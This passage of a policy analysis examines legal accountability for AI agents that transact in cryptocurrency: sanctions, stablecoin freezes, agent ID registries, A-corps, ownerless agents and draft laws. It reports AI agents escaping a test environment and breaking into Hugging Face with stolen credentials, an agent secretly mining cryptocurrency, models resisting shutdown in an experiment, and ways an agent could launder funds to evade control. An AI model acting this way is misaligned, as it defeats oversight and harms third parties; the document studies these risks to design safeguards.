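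Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued the Treasury for sanctioning it. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the mixer's unchangeable smart contracts. The statute let the Treasury block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest, and the court held that nobody can own a program that nobody can control or keep others from using. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. The government can still sanction or prosecute people who use a mixer to launder money.

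A court could give Arbitrum's token holders orders about the ether in the KelpDAO case because they controlled it. The developers of Tornado Cash, the service at issue in *Van Loon*, had given up control of its contracts, so nobody could shut them down even after they were sanctioned. Developers who want to avoid court orders therefore have an incentive to give up their emergency powers, even though users are safer if someone can stop a theft.

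If a mixer has a human operator, the operator can refuse transactions, and so is a control point even if they don't want to be one. Torpey reports that Kruw, who runs the main coordinator for CoinJoin (a way of mixing bitcoin) under a pseudonym, has been criticized for not blocking coins from the Binance theft.

### Does cryptocurrency make agents more dangerous?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates new kinds of harm, which don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They base this on four properties of blockchains: no central party controls them, nobody can change past records, users are known only by addresses, and smart contracts let strangers trade without trusting each other. They describe three new routes to harm:

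- **Autonomy.** Nobody may be able to stop a harmful agent from transacting, or undo what it has done.
- **Anonymity.** Investigators may be unable to connect a payment to an agent, or even to tell that an agent made it.
- **Automaticity.** An agent can recruit helpers by posting a reward in a smart contract, which pays out without anyone having to trust the agent.

They also think evaluators should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent could use it to buy computing power and run copies of itself. Withholding a wallet might not be enough. Marino and Juels cite an agent that Alibaba researchers were developing, which opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being instructed to.

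The paper's claim that no entity can undo a faulty transfer is too strong as a general rule. Tether can destroy and reissue tokens, Sui's validators returned most of the money stolen from Cetus, and Arbitrum's council has twice moved assets without the holder's private key. The paper acknowledges several such exceptions, including stablecoin controls and Ethereum's 2016 reversal. Circle can also freeze USDC, which is used in almost all x402 payments.

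The argument is much stronger for an agent that is trying to avoid control. Such an agent could swap its USDC for ether within seconds of receiving it and pay suppliers directly, without using an exchange. A misaligned agent needs no special skill for this, since thieves have done it for years and described their methods in public. Existing controls were also slow or absent in most of the thefts above, and they worked only in cases involving at least tens of millions of dollars. An issuer might never notice an agent that causes a million losses of $5 each.

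Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The options for stopping it depend heavily on which asset it collects. If the scheme collects USDC, Circle can blacklist the contract, which stops new deposits but also traps whatever the victims have paid in. If it collects USDT on Ethereum, Tether can stop payouts, but new victims can still send money to the frozen contract. If it collects ether and the developer kept no way to switch it off, nobody can stop deposits or payouts.

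An issuer can blacklist an address without knowing who controls it, which weakens the argument about anonymity as it applies to freezing. Identity matters more afterwards, when someone has to pay for the part of the loss that nobody froze. The argument about automatic rewards is the hardest to answer with the evidence here, because none of the freezes above involved an agent's bounty. A contract holding ether would also pay the person who claimed the bounty before most victims knew the bounty existed.

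Marino and Juels suggest that platforms able to freeze funds could require proof of human approval, such as a fingerprint, for unusual transactions. That would help with mistakes like Lobstar Wilde's. They recognise that an agent might trick people into approving payments without checking them carefully, and a dishonest operator would approve them anyway.

### When an agent pays a sanctioned address

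Americans cannot legally deal with people and organisations on the sanctions list kept by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC can impose civil penalties even on someone who didn't know who they were paying. The maximum for one violation is more than $370,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. In theory, a 32-cent payment by an agent could therefore bring a penalty a million times its size. In practice, OFAC considers whether the company had reasonable controls, cooperated and reported the violation itself. Criminal charges require a knowing or wilful violation, but Enzer and colleagues warn that deliberately avoiding any screening could count as knowledge.

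OFAC would probably look first at whoever deployed the agent, if that person controlled the payment or benefited from it. A wallet company faces more legal risk if it signs transactions or fails to run checks that would have stopped them. Issuers may be liable because they can freeze and destroy tokens. A protocol's operators face the most risk if they can block transactions, and much less if nobody can change the code. This gives operators the same incentive to give up control that *Van Loon* created.

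Checking addresses against OFAC's published list is necessary but doesn't catch everything. BlockSec notes that OFAC describes its published addresses as incomplete. In 2026, Tether and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in two wallets linked to Iran's central bank, and OFAC added the addresses to its list afterwards. An agent that had checked only the list before then would have found nothing wrong. Enzer and colleagues recommend adding data from tracing firms and making the agent pause and ask a person when something looks suspicious. These checks add little burden to a large payment but would be impractical for every purchase of a few cents, so a business would need to check its regular sellers in advance.

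Sanctions law also makes it harder to undo a payment. A US company that receives money in which a sanctioned person has an interest must block it and report it to OFAC, normally within ten business days, and can't send it back. An agent programmed to refund every suspicious payment could therefore cause a violation by returning a stranger's unwanted transfer. For example, after OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, someone used it to send small amounts of ether to celebrities who hadn't asked for them. A principal whose agent paid a sanctioned address by mistake may also need OFAC's permission before accepting a refund.

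## Identifying an agent and the person behind it

A stablecoin issuer can freeze an address without knowing who controls it, but a claimant seeking compensation for money that is already gone needs someone to sue. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains how much finding that person depends on registration. A claimant usually starts a case by delivering documents to a person's legal address. A company must register someone to accept documents for it, so the claimant doesn't have to track down its shareholders, but AI agents have no equivalent registration. Courts sometimes let claimants sue "persons unknown", but can't make those people pay until someone finds them.

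### Why agents are hard to name

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call the link between an AI's act and a human principal "thin" identity. Establishing "thick" identity is harder because it requires telling AI agents apart as actors with their own goals. Someone who wants money from a principal needs only thin identity.

Even identifying the agent can be difficult. Arbel and colleagues imagine a user in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source models that probe nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents got onto a defence contractor's network. The logs record a version of the assistant that nobody claims, and the small models no longer exist.

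The same could happen with a payment. Suppose one copy of an agent reads a fake invoice, another company's model judges it genuine, and a second copy of the agent signs the transfer. The models' names don't reliably identify who is responsible, since millions of people may use the same models. Asking who started the group and who controlled the wallet is more useful.

An ID system therefore has to account for copying. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving an ID to each *instance* of an agent, meaning a running copy that works for a particular user and has its own history, tools and memory. The ID could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Ordinary login tokens can't do this because they work with only one service. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents can merge, and that an ID should work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds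 or 20 years.

Some principals will also try not to be found. Arbel and colleagues point out that even well-meaning users have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, since any agent might do something that makes its user liable. They think starting another copy of a model is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one.

### What the main designs would give a court

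Chan and colleagues distinguish between identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Identity binding checks who someone is and links that identity to an agent or its actions. Certification makes claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry both kinds of information. Only identity binding gives a court the name of whoever is behind the agent, but certification could help with other questions, such as whether a payment was authorised. For example, an auditor might certify that hidden instructions had hijacked the agent.

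Certificates are only as reliable as their issuers. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One researcher found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

**Payment-network credentials** rely on checks banks have already made. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, an approved agent signs its web requests with a private key, and the seller checks the signature against a public key in a directory. Mastercard's programme also registers agents. The seller learns that the network recognises the agent, while the issuing bank knows the cardholder's name and can disclose it under a court order. This is a fairly complete form of thin identity, but it covers only payments on the network.

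**ERC-8004** is a standard for agent registries on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. Developers proposed it in August 2025, and the registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. Anyone can register an agent by creating a unique token that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. The owner can add a payment address after proving they control it. The standard's other registries record customer feedback and the results of outside checks.

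This gives a claimant a public, dated record connecting an agent to an address, without a court order. But the standard doesn't require a legal name. The token's owner may be identified only by another anonymous address, and can sell the token.

In August 2026, after a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry and standards bodies, Hadfield and colleagues published a proposal centred on **pseudonymous identifiers**. An agent's principal would register with a third party, and the agent would receive an identifier that works like a licence plate. People dealing with the agent could see that someone is responsible for it without learning who. If the agent caused harm, the registry could disclose the principal's name through legal due process.

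The agent would also have a profile listing the models it uses, what it is allowed to do, and who gave it that permission. A seller could ignore the identifier, check only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A court may find the record of the agent's permissions nearly as useful as the name, because it helps show whether the principal authorised the payment.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, the **Autonomy Under Law Architecture**. An independent registry would tie every AI system to at least one identified legal person. Each system would have a machine-readable legal document setting out its authority, and software would check the agent's actions against that document as they happened. The paper calls revoking the agent's authority a "legal kill switch".

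A court would get the responsible person's name and evidence of the authority in force at the time. Blycha and colleagues also want these checks to apply the relevant legislation and court decisions. Software can easily enforce a $200 limit, but it can't settle whether an agent's mistaken debit payment is authorised, because lawyers still disagree about that. The paper lists testing the system in practice as an open question.

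| Design | What a claimant could get | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-network credential | The cardholder's name, from the issuing bank | Covers only payments on that network |
| ERC-8004 | A public link between an agent and an address | The owner may be anonymous |
| Pseudonymous identifier | The principal's name, after due process | The registry has to cooperate |
| Autonomy Under Law | A responsible person and a record of the agent's authority | Agents outside the system |

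### From a wallet address to a name

Suppose an agent posing as a supplier sends a company an invoice, and the company's purchasing agent pays it $50,000 in USDC. The fraudulent agent has a pseudonymous identifier from a registry. The company has to complete four steps to find that agent's principal.

| Step | Time if it works | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find the receiving address on the ledger | Seconds | The address belongs to a platform that serves many agents |
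| Match the address to an agent ID | Under a second | The agent never registered, or used a new address |
| Get the principal's name from the registry | Probably weeks | The registry is abroad and ignores the request |
| Deliver legal documents to the principal | Days | The principal is a shell company, or someone stole the credential |

The second step is fast only if the company prepared for it. Arbel and colleagues estimate that checking a credential against a registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds, but this requires the agent to have presented a credential. Otherwise the company has to search backwards from the payment address, which is less reliable because an agent can create a new address for every invoice. A careful buyer would make the supplier's agent sign the invoice, including the payment address, with the key registered to its ID. The buyer could then prove the link between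 the address and the ID, even if the address appeared nowhere else.

The third step is likely to be the slowest. Such registries are still proposals, so nobody has measured how long it takes to identify a principal. In a roughly comparable case, Stephen Wilden had still not obtained a name after 130 days because the exchange HTX ignored the court's disclosure order. A registry in the claimant's own country would probably answer sooner. If the registry is abroad, the claimant may need help from a foreign court, which can take many months.

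Sellers could refuse IDs from registries that ignore courts. Web browsers already do something similar with the companies that vouch for websites' identities. In 2011, browser makers stopped trusting the Dutch company DigiNotar after an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates. The threat of refusal would encourage registries to cooperate, but carrying it out would also block every honest agent registered with the same company from buying from those sellers.

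A cooperative registry may still have only the name of a shell company. Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware requires little more than a registered office and a registered agent to form a limited liability company. Since March 2025, companies created in the US have also been exempt from reporting their owners to the Treasury. Even if the registry answers the court promptly and truthfully, the claimant could be left suing a company with no money and no visible owner. To prevent this, the registry has to identify the people who own the company before it issues the ID.

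Tracing a payment through a stolen credential leads to the wrong person. The signature proves that someone used the registered key, but not that the principal or the principal's agent did. Courts should treat a registry record as evidence that the principal can rebut. Principals need a quick way to report theft and cancel the ID, and they should keep their agents' logs, which may be the only way to show that a disputed payment came from somewhere else.

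If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, and the failures are independent, only about 41% of claimants will identify the right person. Even those who do will usually be too late to intercept the money, so the name is mainly useful for a claim against the principal's other assets.

A registry could help a claimant even before anyone learns the principal's name. Hadfield argues that registration can work as an off-switch if businesses have to check it before dealing with an agent, because revoking it cuts off the agent's income quickly. Revocation wouldn't stop the agent from spending money it already has with sellers who don't check. A registry could also accept legal documents on the principal's behalf, as a company's registered agent does. The claimant could then start a case within days, and the judge could order disclosure of the name if the principal didn't respond.

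### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find material that would help them with the test. No payment was involved, but investigators had the same problem of connecting anonymous actions on the internet to the company behind them.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
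|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and find a match |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly discloses its agents' involvement |

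In its technical report, OpenAI describes three pieces of evidence that linked the two investigations. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on a third company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. Its own investigation had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server.

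Attribution took about a week from the end of the intrusion, and nobody used an agent ID. The agents presented credentials that belonged to other people. One agent had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. Agents also sent some of their traffic through an application run by another organisation. An investigator who followed only these clues would have suspected innocent users.

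Comparing records from both ends worked much better, but it depended on OpenAI noticing the activity, preserving the files and contacting Hugging Face. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI anyway, but an operator who wanted to hide could have used a server with no recognisable name and deleted the files. Hadfield and colleagues similarly warn that future attacks may be harder to trace.

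The case also shows that knowing who runs an agent isn't enough to stop it. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity inside its network to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop that run.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, covers several of the things that made attribution possible. Its ten voluntary practices include keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government. They are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to businesses that deploy such agents. The practices are unlikely to influence a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a rented server.

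### Standards and laws

NIST, the US standards agency, is also working on identity for ordinary business agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper published in February, outlines a possible demonstration project. NIST (2026) asked for comments by 2 April on how to identify agents, control what they may do, and audit them. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that someone can't later deny an action. A court would need similar evidence in a payment dispute.

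Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project was still being planned. NIST has since continued the work in a series of blog posts. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for giving agents a strong identity foundation, and in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) set out principles for designing such systems. Neither the paper, the project nor the posts require anyone to register an agent.

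Companies are already identifying agents without waiting for NIST. Blycha and colleagues list several technical standards and products, including Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, that let agents log in and prove what they have permission to use. They argue these tools can show that an agent exists and had technical permission, but can't show who is legally responsible for it. For example, a company's system might record that "purchasing-agent-7" had access to a wallet. If a contractor had set up that agent for three different clients, a court couldn't tell from that record which of them should pay.

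Hadfield found that the United States has no registration systems specifically for AI, while China has them for algorithms and chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That helps buyers who would rather deal with a human, but it doesn't tell them whose AI it is.

### Privacy

Agent IDs could reveal a lot about the people the agents act for. Blockchain payments are public, so anyone who learned which principal was behind an address could see every purchase the agent had made from that address. Chan and colleagues worry that reduced anonymity could threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Attackers could also use IDs to identify valuable agents, learn which websites they often use, and plant malicious instructions there.

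Pseudonyms deal with much of the privacy problem. Hadfield and colleagues propose "pairwise" identifiers. In existing identity systems, these give each business a different identifier for the same user, so two sellers can't compare records to build a profile. A neutral third party could also hold the sensitive data in escrow.

The same protection makes fraud harder to spot. If an agent cheats ten sellers out of $500 each, using a different identifier each time, the losses appear unrelated. Only the registry can tell that one principal was behind them all, so it would need to accept complaints and link them, preferably without waiting for a separate court order in each case.

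Disclosure rules also need to stop people from using weak claims to unmask a rival or critic. The conditions English courts attach to disclosure orders against banks and exchanges, such as the order in Wilden's case, would be a reasonable model.

### Friction for people and ordinary software

If websites demand IDs from agents, people may have to prove that they aren't agents. Arbel and colleagues reply that humans buying things for themselves would face no new requirements. The rule itself would impose none, but sellers would have to enforce it, and an agent can claim to be human to avoid registration. Chan and colleagues note that existing tests for telling people and programs apart are unreliable. They also doubt that an ID system could extend to all ordinary software, which sellers may struggle to distinguish from agents.

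The best approach is to ask for identification only when a transaction is risky enough. Hadfield and colleagues compare this to how people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. An agent could buy a 32-cent data file anonymously but would need identification to open an account or move $50,000. The threshold should apply to total spending over time, like a spending cap.

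The delay is modest for agents. At 100 to 300 milliseconds per check, an agent making 1,000 purchases one after another would spend between about two and five minutes waiting. Sellers could reduce this by storing the result of a successful check for a short time, but the longer they store it, the longer a stolen ID could keep working after it is revoked.

### Weak voluntary uptake

The proposal from Hadfield and colleagues needs no new legislation and could start with companies adopting existing standards. Arbel and colleagues agree that many businesses would want to know whom they could sue, but think this demand won't be enough. Someone an agent harms by accident never had a chance to ask for its ID. Dishonest agents can present false credentials. Some buyers and sellers want anonymity, and others would rather not ask questions that might lose them business.

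The agents that don't register are also likely to cause the most trouble. Suppose 900 of 1,000 agents register and 1% of those cause a serious loss, while 20% of the 100 unregistered agents do. The registry would cover 90% of agents, but only 9 of the 29 harmful ones. Existing registries are probably further from useful coverage than this, since TRM Labs found that most participants in agent payments don't register.

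Arbel and colleagues therefore want the law to require registration and to make businesses check it. A business that fails to verify an agent could be held jointly liable, and unregistered agents could be barred from the legitimate financial system. They also suggest a lighter version covering only high-risk areas such as finance. Their registry would list A-corps, a proposed kind of company that AIs run and humans own, but lawmakers could apply the same duties to a registry of individual agents.

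Hadfield sees a further reason for governments to be involved, since a private registry can set rules for its members but can't create obligations towards outsiders. The victim of a fake invoice may never have joined the registry that the fraudulent agent used, so only a public system could guarantee the victim a way to find the principal.

Joint liability would work best against businesses that have assets and can't easily move, such as exchanges, cloud providers and large shops. It would do little about two unregistered agents paying each other in ether, because neither needs permission from a business that a court can punish. But an agent usually has to deal with such a business to rent computing power or turn its ether into dollars. Lawmakers could start by requiring ID checks at these businesses, which would cover far fewer transactions than a rule for every agent and every purchase.

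## Agents with no owner a court can reach

Knowing a principal's name is of little use if the principal has died, gone bankrupt or moved somewhere a court order has no effect. Some agents may have no principal to name. Suppose an agent cheats a supplier out of $50,000 and holds $200,000 in its wallet. The supplier's options depend on what has become of the principal:

- If the principal has died, the heirs own the wallet, and the supplier can claim against the estate.
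- If the principal is insolvent, a trustee takes over the assets, and the supplier usually has to share them with other creditors.
- If the principal is abroad, the supplier can win at home but needs a foreign court to enforce the judgment.
- If nobody knows who the principal is, the supplier can sue "persons unknown" but has nobody to collect from.

Heirs, trustees and foreign owners have a legal right to the wallet, but they may be unable to open it. If the only private key is on a server that the agent controls, they have no more access to the wallet than the supplier does.

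### How many there are

In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can usefully trace its actions to an accountable person or organisation. Some people release agents deliberately, and others die or disappear while their agents are still running. A chain of sub-agents can also grow so long that the last one has no meaningful link to whoever started the first. Pearson also counts agents as untethered if they are run by a shell company that has a registered owner but no money.

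Nobody seems to have published a count of agents with no owner a court can reach. Pearson says that thousands of people have already set free OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that users install on their home computers and connect to a model of their choice. Few of these bots are likely to hold much money, and investigators could trace many of them through an internet or model provider. The sums also look small so far. TRM Labs' upper estimate for agent payments over x402 since May 2025 was less than $2 million, and most of those agents presumably had principals.

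Forecasts cover all AI agents, not just those without a reachable owner. Arbel and colleagues cite Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who expects billions of agents. If one in 100,000 of a billion agents lost its owner, 10,000 would be running with nobody to answer for them. That fraction is only illustrative, but it shows how a rare failure could still produce many cases.

### How an A-corp would work

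Arbel and colleagues propose the A-corp, a company owned by humans and run by AI that could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a sale of the company would take effect only once publicly recorded.

When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private key and the registry records the matching public key. A digital certificate ties the key to the company. Anything the manager signs with the key binds the A-corp, and anything without a valid signature has no legal effect on it. The manager can also issue tokens that carry narrower powers, for example letting one copy of the agent read network settings and another spend up to $100.

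The registry could publish these limits. If an A-corp's purchasing agent had a $200 limit, a seller's software would reject its order for a $1,000 chair before any money moved. If something went wrong, investigators could follow the signatures from the token back to the manager's key, and from there to the human owner.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job. An A-corp couldn't, because the law would not recognise any separate actor inside it. The cheated supplier would not have to work out which of seventeen copies accepted the money. This rule is simple for victims but harsh on owners, because an A-corp whose manager gives a dishonest agent too much power has to pay for whatever that agent signs, though the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested.

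### From shared money to "thick" identity

The registry supplies thin identity, the link to a human. Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to produce thick identity, meaning that each one would behave like a single actor with fairly stable goals. They don't think anyone needs to look inside the models to bring this about. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Whatever an agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it.
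2. Agents hold these resources through A-corps, and only the right key can spend them.
3. A court can take an A-corp's assets for anything signed in its name, whichever AI signed it.
4. An AI manager therefore risks losing its resources if it shares control with an agent that has different goals.
5. So it gives wide powers only to agents that it expects to share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest.
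6. Managers that judge badly waste their A-corps' money, and those A-corps run out of computing power and disappear.
7. The survivors act coherently, so a fine on the A-corp affects the agents that make its decisions.

The argument is most convincing for an A-corp that runs a business for years, because the A-corp has a reputation and future income to protect, and its manager has time to learn which sub-agents it can trust.

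The case for penalties is less convincing when the agent responsible won't be around to bear them. Pearson describes an agent as a loop of code that keeps calling a language model, and the model, instructions and memories can all change between calls. The version that decided to cheat a supplier may be gone by the time of the judgment, leaving a successor to lose the money. Pearson calls this the incidence problem. Human companies have it too, when managers leave before a scandal comes out. Fining those companies still does some good because shareholders then look for more careful managers, and an A-corp's owners could similarly switch to a better model.

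Another weakness of step 6 is that it rewards A-corps for keeping their money, whether or not they are honest. Suppose each fraud earns $10,000, courts catch one in twenty, and the penalty is $100,000. The expected penalty is only $5,000 per fraud, so a dishonest A-corp grows on average. Even when a badly run A-corp collapses, the people it cheated as it failed may get nothing.

For financial penalties to work, agents also have to respond to them. Pearson thinks most would, since even an agent that only wants to read Proust needs computing power. Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation where readers can change the legal penalties and watch how language models react. The simulation is a useful test of how models respond to a penalty described to them, but it can't show whether a fine would deter an agent that has been running unsupervised for months.

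### Assets a court can seize

In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Gillian Hadfield and the economist Andrew Koh set a simpler condition, that agents must hold assets a court can seize if they are to answer for harm themselves. This doesn't depend on thick identity, because the $50,000 repays the supplier even if losing it has no effect on how any agent behaves.

If an agent with $20,000 causes $1 million of harm, its victims recover two cents on the dollar, and the agent has no financial reason to avoid any harm beyond the first $20,000. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. Pearson compares it to telling a ten-year-old that a mistake will cost $10 million, which may deter the child no more than saying $10,000.

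Lawmakers could require agents to hold a minimum amount of capital, but Pearson warns that a high minimum would drive activity elsewhere, just as an 80% capital requirement for banks would push lending to less regulated firms. A balance sheet can also leave out an agent's biggest risks, as many banks' balance sheets did before 2008. And an untethered agent would need starting capital, which it would have to borrow or have already earned outside the system that the requirement is meant to bring it into.

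Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three levels of registration, with stricter requirements for riskier agents:

- **Basic** registration gives the agent a unique identifier.
- **Standard** registration creates a legal object with defined attributes and offers legal protections as a reward for joining.
- **Full** registration also requires a surety bond, held through a smart contract, and a contract that both people and software can read for settling disputes.

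Only the full level guarantees money for a victim. If the protections at the standard level include limited liability, an operator could get it without posting the bond. Werbach expects registration to give insurers enough information to price agents' risks, which would encourage more operators to register without a government mandate. That could work well for businesses that want customers, but an agent whose owner has vanished has nobody to buy the insurance.

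The A-corp has the same gap because, as Pearson points out, it presupposes an identifiable human owner, which an untethered agent lacks. The A-corp would help mainly by preventing agents from becoming untethered and by giving other businesses a reason to refuse to deal with those that already are.

### Arresting a wallet like a ship

Maritime law has long dealt with valuable property whose owner a court cannot reach. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo et al., 2025) uses it as a model for AI agents. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can separate, so a court could make an agent answerable for debts without deciding whether it is conscious or granting it the rest of the bundle.

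A person who is owed certain debts or has suffered certain injuries can sue a ship itself. In the United States, a marshal arrests the ship in port, and the owner can free it by providing security for the claim. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship, pay the claimants from the proceeds and give the buyer clean title. This can happen even if the owner did nothing wrong. In 1844, the US Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of the *Malek Adhel* because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though the owners hadn't known about the attacks. The owners did keep the cargo.

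Governments already bring cases of this kind against cryptocurrency. In October 2025, US prosecutors filed a forfeiture case against about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion. The case could proceed without the owner appearing in court, but the government already had the coins. Forfeited property goes to the government, which decides whether to pass it on to victims. A rule modelled on ship arrest would let the cheated supplier bring the case directly.

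The rule could also settle who gets paid first. Some maritime claims attach to the ship and are paid before the owner's other debts. After the KelpDAO theft, people with old judgments against North Korea competed with the recent victims for the same frozen ether. A similar priority claim on the ether would have put the victims in a much stronger position.

A claim against an agent should cover only the money left in its wallet, not what it has already paid to honest sellers. A maritime claim can follow a ship to its next buyer, but that buyer has time to investigate before paying millions. A shop that receives 32 cents in USDC doesn't have time to investigate the payment.

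A marshal can seize a ship because it has to enter a port. A court can similarly reach tokens in an exchange account or a freezable stablecoin, because a company can block their transfer. Ether in a self-custodied wallet may never pass through such a company, and an order to arrest it would have no effect until the agent tried to use a business that obeys the court.

### Shells and copies

English law lets a claimant arrest another ship belonging to the same owner, so many shipowners put each ship in a separate company to limit what claimants can seize. A-corps would give people the same incentive to split up their assets. Someone with $1 million could create 100 A-corps with $10,000 each. If one committed a $500,000 fraud, a court could seize only its $10,000, or 1% of the total.

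Arbel and colleagues think registration and capital costs would discourage this. A $50,000 capital minimum would bring the cost of 100 A-corps to $5 million, but it would be far too high for an agent that buys weather data. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if the owners underfunded a company, mixed its funds with their own or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily for A-corps, and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed that owners were escaping liability too easily.

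Piercing the veil takes a lawsuit, and it fails if the owner is unknown or penniless. South African maritime law is more direct, letting claimants arrest a ship that belongs to a different company from the one that owes them, if the same person controls both companies. A similar rule would let victims of one A-corp reach the assets of its sister companies, provided the registry recorded who controlled them.

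An agent might also leave a copy of itself elsewhere before a court took its money. Arbel and colleagues compare copied model weights without resources to DNA in a test tube, because the copy can't do anything until someone runs it. However, this need for computing power limits copies only if sellers refuse unregistered customers. A penalty may also deter an agent less if it knows a copy will carry on. In a July 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that no other copy existed. The experiment didn't test fines, so it supports this idea only indirectly.

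### Is personhood necessary?

According to Arbel and colleagues' summary, Deven Desai and Mark Riedl argue in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) that existing technical and commercial systems already restrain much bad behaviour by agents, and that responsibility should stay with people and the companies that deploy them. Hadfield and colleagues note that tort, property and company law can hold people accountable without giving AIs rights, and that operators could use legal personhood to shift liability onto an agent. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki went further in 2018, arguing for a ban on companies run by algorithms because he thought they would mostly be useful for crime.

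Desai and Riedl are probably right about most agents today. If a solvent company deploys an agent that cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the company, and putting an A-corp between them might only reduce what the supplier can collect. Arbel and colleagues answer that a human often can't predict or prevent what an agent does, so holding only the human liable won't stop the harm. That argument supports deterring agents more than it supports shielding owners, because a supplier who has lost $50,000 needs the money whether or not the owner could have foreseen the fraud.

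The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that an AI has no money to lose and no body to imprison. An A-corp would have money to lose, but Harari also warns that company status would give AIs a master key to the financial and political system. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a shorter version of the A-corp proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, replies that agents are entering that system anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make them easier to control.

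### The bills in Argentina and Delaware

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 that would let AI agents run "automated companies". Muñoz's *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (2026) reports that the bill would replace a 1972 companies law and has raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill then stalled. The government revived it on 11 August, according to Ybarra's *Senado* (2026), and La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists disagreed about it before the Senate committee.

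Under the bill, an automated company would have to pay from its own assets for harm its agents caused. CLS Blue Sky Blog supports that rule but calls the bill's labelling requirement "A label, not a leash". Without a registry of keys or disclosure of the ultimate owners, a victim may be unable to show which company's agent was responsible.

Delaware's proposal is more detailed and more cautious. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create a type of company called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. A single Delaware business would own each AIC, having first satisfied the state that it could switch the agent off. Each AIC would operate in a supervised trial of up to 24 months, during which it could deal only with organisations, not individuals.

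Two parts of the draft would especially help claimants. An AIC's assets must exceed its debts by a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that much in cash or very safe short-term securities. Stablecoins probably don't count, so a court would have something to seize at a bank or broker. A court would also presume that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows, and that the agent intends the foreseeable results of its actions. In the earlier example of the mispriced phones, the court would therefore presume that an AIC knew about the mistake its agent had noticed.

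| | Delaware | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Draft, expected in the legislature in 2027 | In a Senate committee in August 2026 |
| Owner | One identified Delaware business | No disclosure of ultimate owners |
| Money for claims | A minimum, matched in cash or safe securities | The company's assets |
| Warning to others | "AIC" in the name, and disclosures before dealing | "Automatizada" in the name |
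| Shutdown | The state can dissolve the company on reasonable suspicion | Ordinary legal process |

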